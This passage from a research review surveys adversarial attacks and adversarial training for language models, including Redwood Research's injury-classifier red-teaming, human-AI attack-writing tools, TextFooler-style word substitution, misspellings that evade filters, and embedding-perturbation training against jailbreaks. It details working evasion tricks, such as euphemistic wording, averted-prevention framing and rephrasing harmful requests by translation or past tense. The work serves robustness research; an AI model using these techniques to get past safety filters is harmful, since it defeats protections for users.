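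This is a worst case, so it doesn't contradict Wallace and colleagues' gains over 20 rounds. Their best model still got 15.6% of the test wrong, an error rate at which the bound offers no guarantee. But the stall may not be rare. When Shirali and colleagues simulated the process by giving more weight to misclassified examples in SNLI and in an image dataset, the error stopped falling before reaching zero, although a perfect score was possible.

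The outlook is worse when some labels are wrong. No model can learn to predict randomly labelled cases, so if their share is larger than ε, they eventually make up a substantial part of the training mixture. Light validation creates the same problem for questions that fool a model.

### Newer models and newer data

No one appears to have repeated either controlled experiment with a current large language model. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* describes people writing questions to fool such models but leaves training on updated sets of these questions to future work. Other researchers have asked whether people need to write the difficult examples at all.

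For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write NLI examples, which crowdworkers labeled and, where necessary, revised. They started from MultiNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model's predictions had wavered during training, and prompted GPT-3 to write new examples with similar reasoning. One of these pairs "1 percent of the seats were vacant" with "99 percent of the seats were occupied". Workers revised only 3.5% of the examples the researchers kept.

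Training on the resulting 102,885 examples gave better scores on all eight outside test sets than training on MultiNLI, which is four times larger. The gain on ANLI was 9%, although no person had tried to fool a model. The method still used a model's uncertainty to guide the choice of examples, so it kept part of the adversarial idea while a machine did most of the writing.

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) aimed for variety of subject and style instead of difficulty. They generated about 685,000 examples in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. On 11 unfamiliar tasks that test whether one text is consistent with another, a small T5 model trained on this data did about 7% better than one trained on whichever of MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI worked best. For the largest T5 model, the advantage was about 2%.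 Their training set was about four times the size of ANLI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it suggests that broad coverage can matter more than attacks when the test is unfamiliar.

Narrow coverage remains a problem for chat models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests when someone merely translates them or puts them in the past tense. It attributes this to small, fixed training sets that cover too little of the language people use.

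## Software that helps people write attacks

Better tools could reduce the work of writing an attack while leaving a person in charge of the result. Two projects tried this. Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers finished questions to accept, edit or reject, and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research gave writers a program that showed which words to change. Both tools made attacks faster to produce, but it is less clear whether they helped writers find new weaknesses or only produce more of the kinds of sentences the software tended to suggest.

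### Questions suggested by a model

In *Models in the Loop*, workers attacked an ELECTRA model that had been trained partly on SynQA's questions. Only 1.86% of unaided attempts fooled it, and workers spent about 81 minutes (4,863 seconds) per validated attack.

Bartolo and colleagues call their remedy a generative annotation assistant. When a worker highlights an answer in the passage and presses a button, BART, the same text-generating model that wrote SynQA's questions, generates a question for that answer. The worker can submit it, rewrite it, ignore it or ask for another.

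BART can write many questions for one answer, so the software has to choose which to show first. The researchers tried three orders. The first began with the questions to which BART gave the highest probability, which tended to be well formed and simple. The second began with questions that fooled the target, the ELECTRA model. The software tested each question on that model in advance and put first those where the model's answer shared the fewest words with the intended one. The third began with the questions where the ELECTRA model's confidence in its answer was lowest.

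As with SynQA, a question that seems to fool the model may simply be faulty. The researchers accepted this because they expected a flawed question near a real weakness to give a worker a better start than a sound question the model could easily answer.

They compared twenty settings and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Workers had no help in two of the settings. In three, they wrote ordinary questions with suggestions from a generator trained on SQuAD. In nine, they tried to fool the target, with suggestions from generators trained on SQuAD, on AdversarialQA or on both. In the other six, they did the same but the software also proposed the answer, so a worker could in principle submit a question without writing a word. The table shows some of the settings in which workers tried to fool the target.

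| Help given to the worker | Median seconds per question | Fooling rate | Seconds per validated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| SQuAD generator, model-fooling questions first | 62.6 | 4.66% | 1,750 |
| AdversarialQA generator, model-fooling questions first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| The same, with suggested answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |
| AdversarialQA generator, likely questions first, with suggested answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |

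The best setting cut the time per attack from 81 minutes to 11. Model-fooling question suggestions did not help workers write questions faster, but more of their questions succeeded, which raised *p* in the earlier cost formula. Suggested answers raised *p* further and also saved time, which lowered *w*.

Much of the extra success came from the software. One group of workers received model-fooling suggestions from the SQuAD generator but was not asked to fool the target model. Their questions fooled it 4.02% of the time, more than twice the rate of unaided workers who were trying to fool it. A worker with such an assistant is partly a checker, who picks sound questions from those a program has already tested against the target. SynQA used a vote among six models for this checking instead of a person.

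The 11-minute figure also leaves out the work of writing AdversarialQA's 30,000 human attacks, which the generator was trained on. A project in a new field would have no such attacks to train on. With a generator trained only on ordinary questions, the best time was 1,750 seconds (29 minutes), still a large reduction.

### More attacks and uneven training data

The researchers trained a new ELECTRA model on each set of 2,000 questions. The table shows F1 scores on the three AdversarialQA test sets and the average over the twelve outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

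| Training questions | Attacks on BiDAF | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on RoBERTa | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD generator, uncertain questions first | 51.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| AdversarialQA generator, likely questions first, with suggested answers | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| AdversarialQA generator, model-fooling questions first, with suggested answers | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

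None of the eighteen aided groups matched the unaided attackers on the BiDAF test or on the outside datasets. On the two harder tests, the results depended on the generator's training data. All six groups whose generator had trained on AdversarialQA alone beat the unaided attackers on both tests, while all six whose generator had trained on SQuAD alone did worse on both. The harder tests come from the same collection as the AdversarialQA training questions, so some of the gain is probably due to the similarity between the training and test questions.

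The setting that produced the most attacks per hour was a worse source of training data than the setting with likely questions on all four measures, although 9.46% of its questions had fooled the target, compared with 5.63% in the other setting. Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate as a sign of variety in the data, but these scores give little support for that. Some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

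Adding ordinary data reversed most of the losses. The researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set and compared the resulting models. The model trained on the set written with likely questions and suggested answers scored 53.9 on the BiDAF attacks and 59.7 on the outside datasets, while the model trained on the unaided set scored 53.2 and 60.1. The aided model still led by 9.3 points on the BERT attacks and 4.6 on the RoBERTa attacks. Workers had spent 38.5 seconds on each aided question, less than the 57.2 seconds that unaided workers spent on an ordinary question. These results are the best argument for the assistants for a developer who will mix the data anyway.

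### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research wanted a model that would practically never fail, as a small-scale rehearsal for AI systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a task in which people could easily recognise a failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored the new sentence and blocked it if it seemed to describe someone being injured. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as death and illness. A failure was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through.

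The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then collected three kinds of attack and retrained the classifier after each.

| Kind of attack | Training snippets | Labelled as injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

For the first kind, contractors typed a story into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit it once the score fell below 5%, if they believed the last sentence contained an injury. Labellers agreed with them less than half the time, so only about 690 of the 1,492 snippets were genuine attacks. The rest still went into the training set, with the labellers' labels.

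The team then used GPT-3 to paraphrase the human-written attacks. The prompt told it to change the names and details of a story but keep the key events, especially any injury implied in the last sentence. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a machete in Freddy's back becomes a stab in Toby's side. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already caught and continued until each story had between 5 and 10 that it missed. People labelled these, because a paraphrase can easily lose the injury, and found that about four in five were not injurious. The rest gave the team roughly 2,600 real attacks, nearly four times as many as the contractors had written by hand. The low yield was acceptable because checking a paraphrase is much quicker than writing an attack.

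### Changing one word at a time

The third kind of attack came from the rewriting tool. A contractor began with a story that already contained an injury and tried to lower the classifier's score for it without removing the injury. The program highlighted the tokens that most affected the score. It found them by computing how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same kind of calculation to alter images directly, but here the program used it only to choose which tokens to highlight.

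Clicking on a token opened a menu of replacements. A separate language model proposed words that plausibly fit, and the program ranked them by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The contractor picked one that kept the injury intact, so that the label stayed correct.

In one logged session, the writer alternated between accepting suggested replacements and editing by hand. At 3:27 pm, the text described a character who expects to search more than a hundred bodies in a ruined building, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 67%. By 3:42, suggested replacements had lowered the score to 6.6%. The writer then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 11%. More replacements cut it to 0.59%, another manual edit raised it to 7.2%, and by 3:50 it was 0.2%, low enough to pass. By then, the search for survivors had become "a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze",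 in a sentence that few people would write unprompted.

According to Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and patience. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. One approach that worked was to say that something must happen to prevent an injury, and then that it did not happen. For example, Jackie has to press a button before the timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. Another was poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" in place of blood. When the team found an approach that worked, they wrote variations on it.

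### Minutes per attack as a measure of robustness

Ziegler and colleagues measured the classifier's robustness by how long contractors took to find one successful attack. The table gives the average in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After training on all three kinds of attack | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

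Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors with the tool needed to break the classifier, and multiplied it by 2.2 for contractors without the tool. The tool cut the time by about a third against the original classifier and by about 40% against the final one. So contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than contractors without it had needed to break the original.

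Time is easier to measure than the fooling rate, because a writer who spends twenty minutes adjusting a single story could be counted as making one attempt or fifty. But the time an attack takes depends on the attacker as well as the model. In *Models in the Loop*, every group attacked the same ELECTRA model, yet the time per attack ranged from 81 minutes to 11 depending on the help people had. Times can therefore be compared only when the writers, the tools and the rules for success stay the same.

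Redwood's main comparison meets that condition fairly well. Each day for two weeks, each contractor received a randomly chosen classifier without knowing which one. Two other people checked every attack, and a third settled disagreements. The figures for writing attacks without the tool come from a smaller experiment, which explains the wide interval around 44 minutes.

The successful attacks were also fairly weak. One researcher rated ten examples aimed at each classifier without knowing which classifier each example targeted. In the worst example against the first classifier, a character looks at an injured hand and hears "It's your only one!", which implies that the other hand is gone. In the worst example against the last, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. Because of a misunderstanding with the contractor firm,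 the people who checked these attacks could not answer "unsure", so many doubtful cases counted as injuries. A contractor would presumably have needed more than 26 minutes to find a clear case.

But clear failures remained. One of the researchers, using the same tool, spent about an hour on a story that the classifier let through. It ends with "His heart exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a long clause about camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

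*Redwood Research's current project*, an early description of the work, sets the goal of a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt likely to produce an injury. Contractors in the timed attacks had a somewhat easier task, because they could write the final sentence themselves instead of having to get the story generator to produce it. Even so, they could break it in under half an hour, so the classifier fell far short of Redwood's goal.

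Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test on 100,033 snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, every version of the classifier missed two or three injuries. The first version missed only two, which left hardly any room for improvement. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet readers found the stories that got through about as good as unfiltered ones.

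More encouragingly, the last classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, and the attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on those versions. The training therefore seems to have left some old weaknesses in place but created few new ones.

### How the project's leader revised the verdict

The paper presents the doubled times as a gain in robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Daniel Ziegler, the project's leader, was more critical soon afterwards. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) asked him how good the results were, and he called them "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a far lower failure rate on ordinary text but got no improvement there. It had made some progress against the attacks it trained on, but Ziegler thought it had probably made little against some others.

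Ziegler partly blamed the definition of injury, which was so broad that the classifier had to get borderline cases right. These were the cases that contractors found. Ziegler would now train on a broad definition and test on a narrow one, so that misjudging a borderline case would not count as a failure.

Redwood also regretted its choice of task. The classifier usually failed because it did not understand a sentence, and a larger model would understand more sentences. Redwood was more worried about a capable system that causes harm through deliberate, skilful action, and a test of reading comprehension reveals little about this risk. The team next worked on simpler tasks in which a program can check the label, which removes the wait for human labellers and the main difficulty of attacking text.

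Infrequent retraining probably mattered as well. The team updated the target model once during the manual round and once during the tool-assisted round, so a contractor who found a working trick could keep using it for a long time. Wallace and colleagues had got more varied attacks by retraining their target after every round.

### Do suggestions widen a writer's range?

An assistant that proposes a whole question gives the writer an idea for an attack, while Redwood's menu of words only helps the writer carry out an idea they already have.

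For whole questions, the evidence suggests that software assistance reduces variety. The aided questions were good training for tests that resembled the generator's training data and poorer training for most others. Workers also readily used the software, requesting an average of 0.73 suggestions per question when they chose the answer themselves and 0.91 when the software proposed the answer too. Bartolo and colleagues think the second arrangement felt more like checking, with workers asking for new suggestions until they saw one they liked. These averages don't show how much workers rewrote the suggestions, and test scores measure variety only indirectly. Counting distinct words and near-duplicates in aided and unaided questions, as Wallace and colleagues did for their three groups, would measure it more directly.

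Redwood's contractors also wrote a narrow range of attacks, but the word menu is probably not the main reason, since someone with different habits used the same tool to write the exploding heart attack. Filan suggested that starting from existing violent stories might leave many kinds of attack untried. Ziegler agreed that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed, but he pointed out that attacks close to the original stories are useful for improving ordinary reliability. The menu did offer the writers damaging words that they might never have tried, though the mummified bodies suggest that it also made their prose somewhat less natural.

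People who write without suggestions also drift into odd language when the target model is strong. Romero Diaz and colleagues, the three specialists who attacked the SynQA model unaided, admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They used tangled syntax because the model handled ordinary wording so well, and they doubt that such questions help with real use. Aided writers should be compared with people like these, whose choice of wording was already constrained by a strong model.

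In *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, You and Lowd (2022) argue for combining people and programs because people know the language and programs can probe a model faster and more thoroughly. In preliminary trials, attacks made by both together worked better than attacks by either alone. However, the researchers themselves were the participants, and they had not yet run a proper user study.

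More recent studies of attacks written by language models alone give reason for caution about the suggestions models make to human writers. According to *AutoRed* (2025), methods that start from example prompts produce attacks similar in meaning to those examples. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tried to increase variety by having the model write as different people, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Personas of ordinary users, used alone, made the attacks more varied but less successful. The paper warns that personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real people's expertise and experience. If suggestions from writing assistants are similarly limited, ranking them by how well they fool the target could favour a narrow set of tricks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success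 rate, which would also make sense for people writing with a model's help.

Software can also help writers without suggesting any words. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes visual tools that help professional red-teamers see which parts of the prompt space they have explored. In 2022, Romero Diaz and colleagues had asked for similar charts showing which kinds of question are rare in the target's training data, so that writers could focus on those. They also wanted a score for how natural a question sounds and a place to record which strategies had worked. They did not build or test such an interface, so it is unknown whether it would save as much time as a ready-made question.

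## Attacks made without human writers: word substitution and perturbed vectors

Redwood's rewriting tool proposed replacement words, and a contractor chose among them. A program can also make that choice, using a measure of similarity in place of a human reader. Such programs turn labelled sentences into thousands of attacks, but many are faulty and few pass strict checks. Two other methods avoid writing altogether. One collects misspellings that people already use online, and the other alters numbers inside the model.

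### How TextFooler alters a sentence

The program that most later studies use for comparison is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the target model's answers and confidence scores. It starts from a sentence that the model classifies correctly and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall, leaving out words such as "the" and "none".
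2. For the top word, look up the 50 nearest words in a collection of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and drop any below a set similarity.
3. Keep only candidates that are the same part of speech and that leave the whole sentence close to the original, as judged by a second model that compares sentences.
4. Try each remaining candidate on the target. If any of them flips the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

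One film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target model, an older kind of neural network, correctly classified it as negative. After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the model classified it as positive. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the first two of the three word replacements must have lowered the model's confidence without changing the label. Readers would still take the sentence as a complaint, though "engineered" is milder than "contrived".

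On short film reviews like this one, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries to the model per review. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead of the top-ranked ones, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from the ranking.

A fixed list of neighbours is the same in every context, so TextFooler once turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses BERT to suggest words that fit each position, based on the whole sentence and in a single pass. It also skips the sentence comparison at every step, and took 16 seconds per long film review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

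A substitute word can fit the context and still change the sentence's meaning. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers. On NLI, people chose the recorded label for 90% of the original pairs but 70% of the altered ones. In one pair, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", and the hypothesis was that all of them do. The model switched from contradiction to neutral, which Li and colleagues count as an error. Strictly, though, neither "some" nor "many" rules out "all", so neutral is arguably the better answer.

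### Why the search is too slow for training

A 12-word sentence with ten possible replacements for each word has more than three trillion altered versions. TextFooler tries only a tiny share of them, but it is still slow. Yoo and Qi found that it took 17,268 seconds, almost five hours, to attack 1,000 long film reviews. At that speed, attacking all 20,000 reviews in their training set would take four days, and the attacks would start to go out of date once the model had trained on them.

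Yoo and Qi's faster attack, A2T, ranks words by how the loss responds to each one, using a single calculation instead of deleting the words one by one. It also uses a smaller model to compare sentences. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. Yoo and Qi also saved time by making new attacks only once per pass through the training data and limiting them to 20% of the size of that data. Making more did not reliably improve robustness.

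Training BERT on A2T's attacks protected it well against A2T but unevenly against other attack programs. On long film reviews, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%. On Yelp business reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews improved by half a percentage point.

Yoo and Qi also tried using BERT to propose the replacements. Training on the resulting attacks lowered ordinary accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset. They suspect that some replacements changed the meaning, so the model would have trained on wrong labels.

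### Attacks that change the meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's altered sentences were similar to the originals, and the answers were favourable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In one, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found that half of the altered sentences had more errors than their originals.

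*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found similar results for a range of attack programs. Most fooled the classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer applied.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity for words and sentences until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its original meaning, and they rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT.

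| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The word requirement mattered most, since removing it alone brought the rate on Yelp reviews back up to 74.6%. A more thorough search, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters its best attempts, barely helped. On short film reviews, it succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict rules and needed more than 4,400 queries per review, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

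Valid machine-made attacks are therefore scarce too. From 9,595 labelled film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 attacks, while the stricter version produced only 825. Each attack also started from an already labelled sentence written by a person.

Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data, and neither made the model significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had found a small benefit from training on TextFooler's attacks, which raised BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an earlier genetic attack, had found no benefit.

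For training, an altered sentence can change in meaning as long as its original label is still correct. A long, hostile film review usually stays hostile after one bad replacement, but in NLI a single word can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a running kid and the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the program changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from entailment to neutral, but the program keeps the old one.

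Generating a new text can avoid some of the awkwardness of altering an old one. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, found the words that most influenced a hate speech classifier and had GPT-2, a small language model, write new text from those words and the opposite label. The source texts came from the dataset written by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. Raters found 73% of the new texts natural, compared with 53% of those altered by TextFooler, but only 21% of the new texts fooled the classifier, while 69% of TextFooler's did. Training on 150 of the new texts raised the classifier's F1 on HateCheck from 55.0 to 56.7, while training on 150 of TextFooler's raised it to 55.6. Both gains are small, but the new texts helped more even though they fooled the classifier less often.

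### People and programs under the same rules

If programs fail under strict rules, people might still find valid replacements. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people attack a model the way a program does. They gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews that a RoBERTa model could classify by sentiment. The workers could replace single words but not add or remove any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They saw the model's confidence after every change, and colours showed which words most affected its classification.

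Mozes and colleagues ran four word-substitution attacks on the same 170 reviews. Two of them, BAE and SememePSO, find replacement words differently from the other two. Separate raters then judged the sentiment and naturalness of every altered review.

| Attacker | Flipped the label | Flips that kept the sentiment | Mean queries per valid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
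| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer queries than the programs, but their attacks were the least likely to keep the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of valid attacks of 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. Among successful attacks that kept the sentiment, raters found no significant difference in naturalness between those written by people and those generated by any of the programs.

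People made few queries, but they were much slower than TextFooler. Workers took 111 minutes on average to attack four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. That comes to more than an hour and a half per valid attack, partly because the workers had to try at least 15 changes per review. TextFooler took about 17 seconds per review in Yoo and Qi's timing. The query comparison also slightly favours people, because it leaves out the queries needed to colour the words.

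TextFooler's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the raters judged whole reviews. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the sentence's meaning, but raters still found the review very negative because of the rest of it. The human attacker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes". Both attacks count as valid, although neither keeps the meaning of the sentence.

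These results suggest that human attacks are not always better, at least for single-word replacements. The rules kept workers from using most of the techniques that make human attacks distinctive, such as denying somebody else's opinion. When the same workers could write a review from scratch, they fooled the model 80% of the time, though Mozes and colleagues did not analyse how many of those reviews were valid. People also write attacks that no program could produce by swapping words in an existing sentence, so a model that resists TextFooler may still be fooled by people. Sinha and colleagues tested resistance to human attacks separately.

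### Spellings that people already use

Many of the tricks people already use to get past online filters are misspellings. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million texts, including hateful comments and sensitive search queries. They call their method ANTHRO.

ANTHRO matches words by sound, using an extended version of an old system for indexing surnames. The old system keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version also treats lookalikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter, and it limits how many characters may differ to exclude words that merely sound alike. For example, "dirrrty" counts as a spelling of "dirty". To attack a classifier, ANTHRO ranks the words as TextFooler does and replaces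 each with the collected spelling that most lowers the classifier's confidence.

Programs that invent typos produce many that few people use. Le and colleagues altered a few common insults with ANTHRO and with TextBugger, a typo program, and found that 82% of ANTHRO's spellings and 52% of TextBugger's had each been written by at least 50 Reddit users. ANTHRO had an advantage because its source texts included Reddit comments. Readers also judged that its spellings preserved the meaning better. TextBugger sometimes produced a different word, such as "dub" for "dumb".

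Training on collected spellings protected BERT substantially. Le and colleagues gathered a second set of spellings from 34 million news comments, separate from the texts used to build the attack, and trained BERT on examples altered with them. ANTHRO's success rate fell from 72% to 41% on toxic comments and from 82% to 30% on hate speech. The training was less effective against attacks that could combine real spellings with TextBugger's typos. These attacks still succeeded on 72% of toxic comments.

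The spellings require no human writers, and the original labels usually still apply. But they cover only one way people evade filters, so a classifier that recognises every spelling of an insult can still miss the message about snakes in the grass.

### Training on perturbed vectors

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Unlike words, these numbers can change by a tiny amount, so developers can attack a model by adjusting them, much as Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted pixels. Developers now use these attacks in training to protect chat models from jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request.

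Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the standard method. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, such as a refusal. E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request. The first step finds the small change δ to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely:

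δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | E(x) + δ), with the change to each token no larger than ε

The second step adjusts the model so that the safe answer becomes more likely than the harmful one in spite of that change:

J(θ) = α × average of [log p(h | E(x) + δ*) − log p(s | E(x) + δ*)] over H + average of [−log p(y | x)] over D

H is the set of harmful requests and D is a set of ordinary requests x with good answers y. The weight α works as in the earlier objective. Without the D term, the model could minimise the loss by refusing every request.

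When an attack is made by perturbing the embeddings of a harmful request, no one has to write it. No one has to label it either, because the request was already harmful and the safe answer stays correct. Someone still has to supply the harmful requests, with a safe and a harmful answer to each. Nobody can check the altered embeddings by reading them, because they generally don't correspond to any words.

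Developers can also alter the numbers that later layers of the model compute. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), those layers process more abstract features, so changes there can expose weaknesses even when developers have no input that triggers them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applied such changes to the embeddings and three deeper layers, using 16 small steps to find each change. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cuts the computation further by finding attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons.

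It isn't obvious why training a model against embedding changes that match no text should help it resist real prompts. Fu and Wang studied a simplified model that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They proved that larger embedding changes during training lower the upper bound on the model's error when someone attacks the input itself. This makes the benefit plausible, but refusing harmful requests is a very different task from linear regression.

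The experimental results are strong. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested several models on 40 harmful requests, including versions that used jailbreaks written by people. They also proposed a change to the objective. Instead of averaging the adversarial losses L, their method, WARDEN, minimises a quantity built around

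τ × log(average of exp(L / τ))

This is close to the ordinary average when τ is large, but when τ is small, the examples with the highest losses dominate, so training concentrates on the attacks the model handles worst. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. GCG is a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request.

| Training | Human-written jailbreaks that worked | GCG attacks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
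|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 2.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Perturbed embeddings with WARDEN | 0.5% | 12.5% | 100% |

Making models more robust sometimes made them less useful. One WARDEN version of Llama 3 8B resisted every attack in the test but answered only 26 of 40 simple, harmless requests.

Training on sentences as well as vectors may still protect a model better than training on vectors alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested MixAT, a 2025 method that trains on both reworded prompts and altered embeddings. On Zephyr, an average of 1.25% of attacks succeeded against MixAT, compared with 7.5% against the model they trained on altered embeddings alone.

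Training on vectors clearly protected Zephyr against jailbreaks that people had already written, but the study did not have people attack the trained models. GCG succeeded more often than those jailbreaks, perhaps because it can search for a weakness in the model it is attacking, and people attacking the model directly may have the same advantage. Fixed tests also predicted SynQA's live results poorly, and translating a harmful request is still enough to defeat some adversarially trained chat models.

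## Learning to imitate human attackers from a small sample

TextFooler and similar programs alter sentences by fixed rules. A program can instead learn from human attacks and write similar ones, as SynQA's generator did after training on 30,000 questions. Sinha and colleagues tested how much this protects a classifier when the program learns from only one round of attacks. They trained a program on round 1 of ANLI to write similar hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on these hypotheses got 43.4% of the round 2 attacks right, compared with 32.5% for one trained without them.

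Their version of the training loop adds a set of synthetic attacks, a_g, to the human ones:

model θ₀ → human attacks a₀ + synthetic attacks a_g → model θ₁

They then tested θ₁ on the later human rounds, a₁ and a₂, which neither the classifier nor the generator had seen. A stronger generator could improve the classifier just by passing on its knowledge, so they used T5 as the generator, describing it as no more capable than BERT. This is only roughly true, since T5 scored 91% on MultiNLI, against 89% for BERT.

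### Two ways to imitate an attack

Both methods divide each example into xᵢ, which the attacker leaves unchanged, and xₒ, which the attacker writes. In NLI, xᵢ is the premise and xₒ is the hypothesis. Hate speech entries have no such division, so Sinha and colleagues treated the first half of each entry as xᵢ.

In direct imitation, T5 learns to write the hypothesis from the premise and the label y. Training minimises

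L = −Σₖ log p(token k of xₒ | xᵢ, y, earlier tokens)

which is small when T5 gives a high probability to the words the person actually wrote. T5 then writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each round 1 example. The label it was asked for becomes the recorded label, and nobody checks it.

One passage says that a film by Tiffanie DeBartolo had a very limited release in 1996. When prompted for a contradiction, T5 generated the claim that the film "was widely released in 1994". This attack is valid, and all three versions of BERT the researchers tested wrongly labeled it "neutral". Other outputs, such as "The loss of the shirt is to take on great film productions", make no sense.

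The second method, imitation with controlled exploration, tries to get more of the labels right by steering T5 as it writes:

1. Train T5 on the round 1 examples to do two jobs, writing a hypothesis for a premise and predicting the label of a finished pair.
2. Train a very small classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
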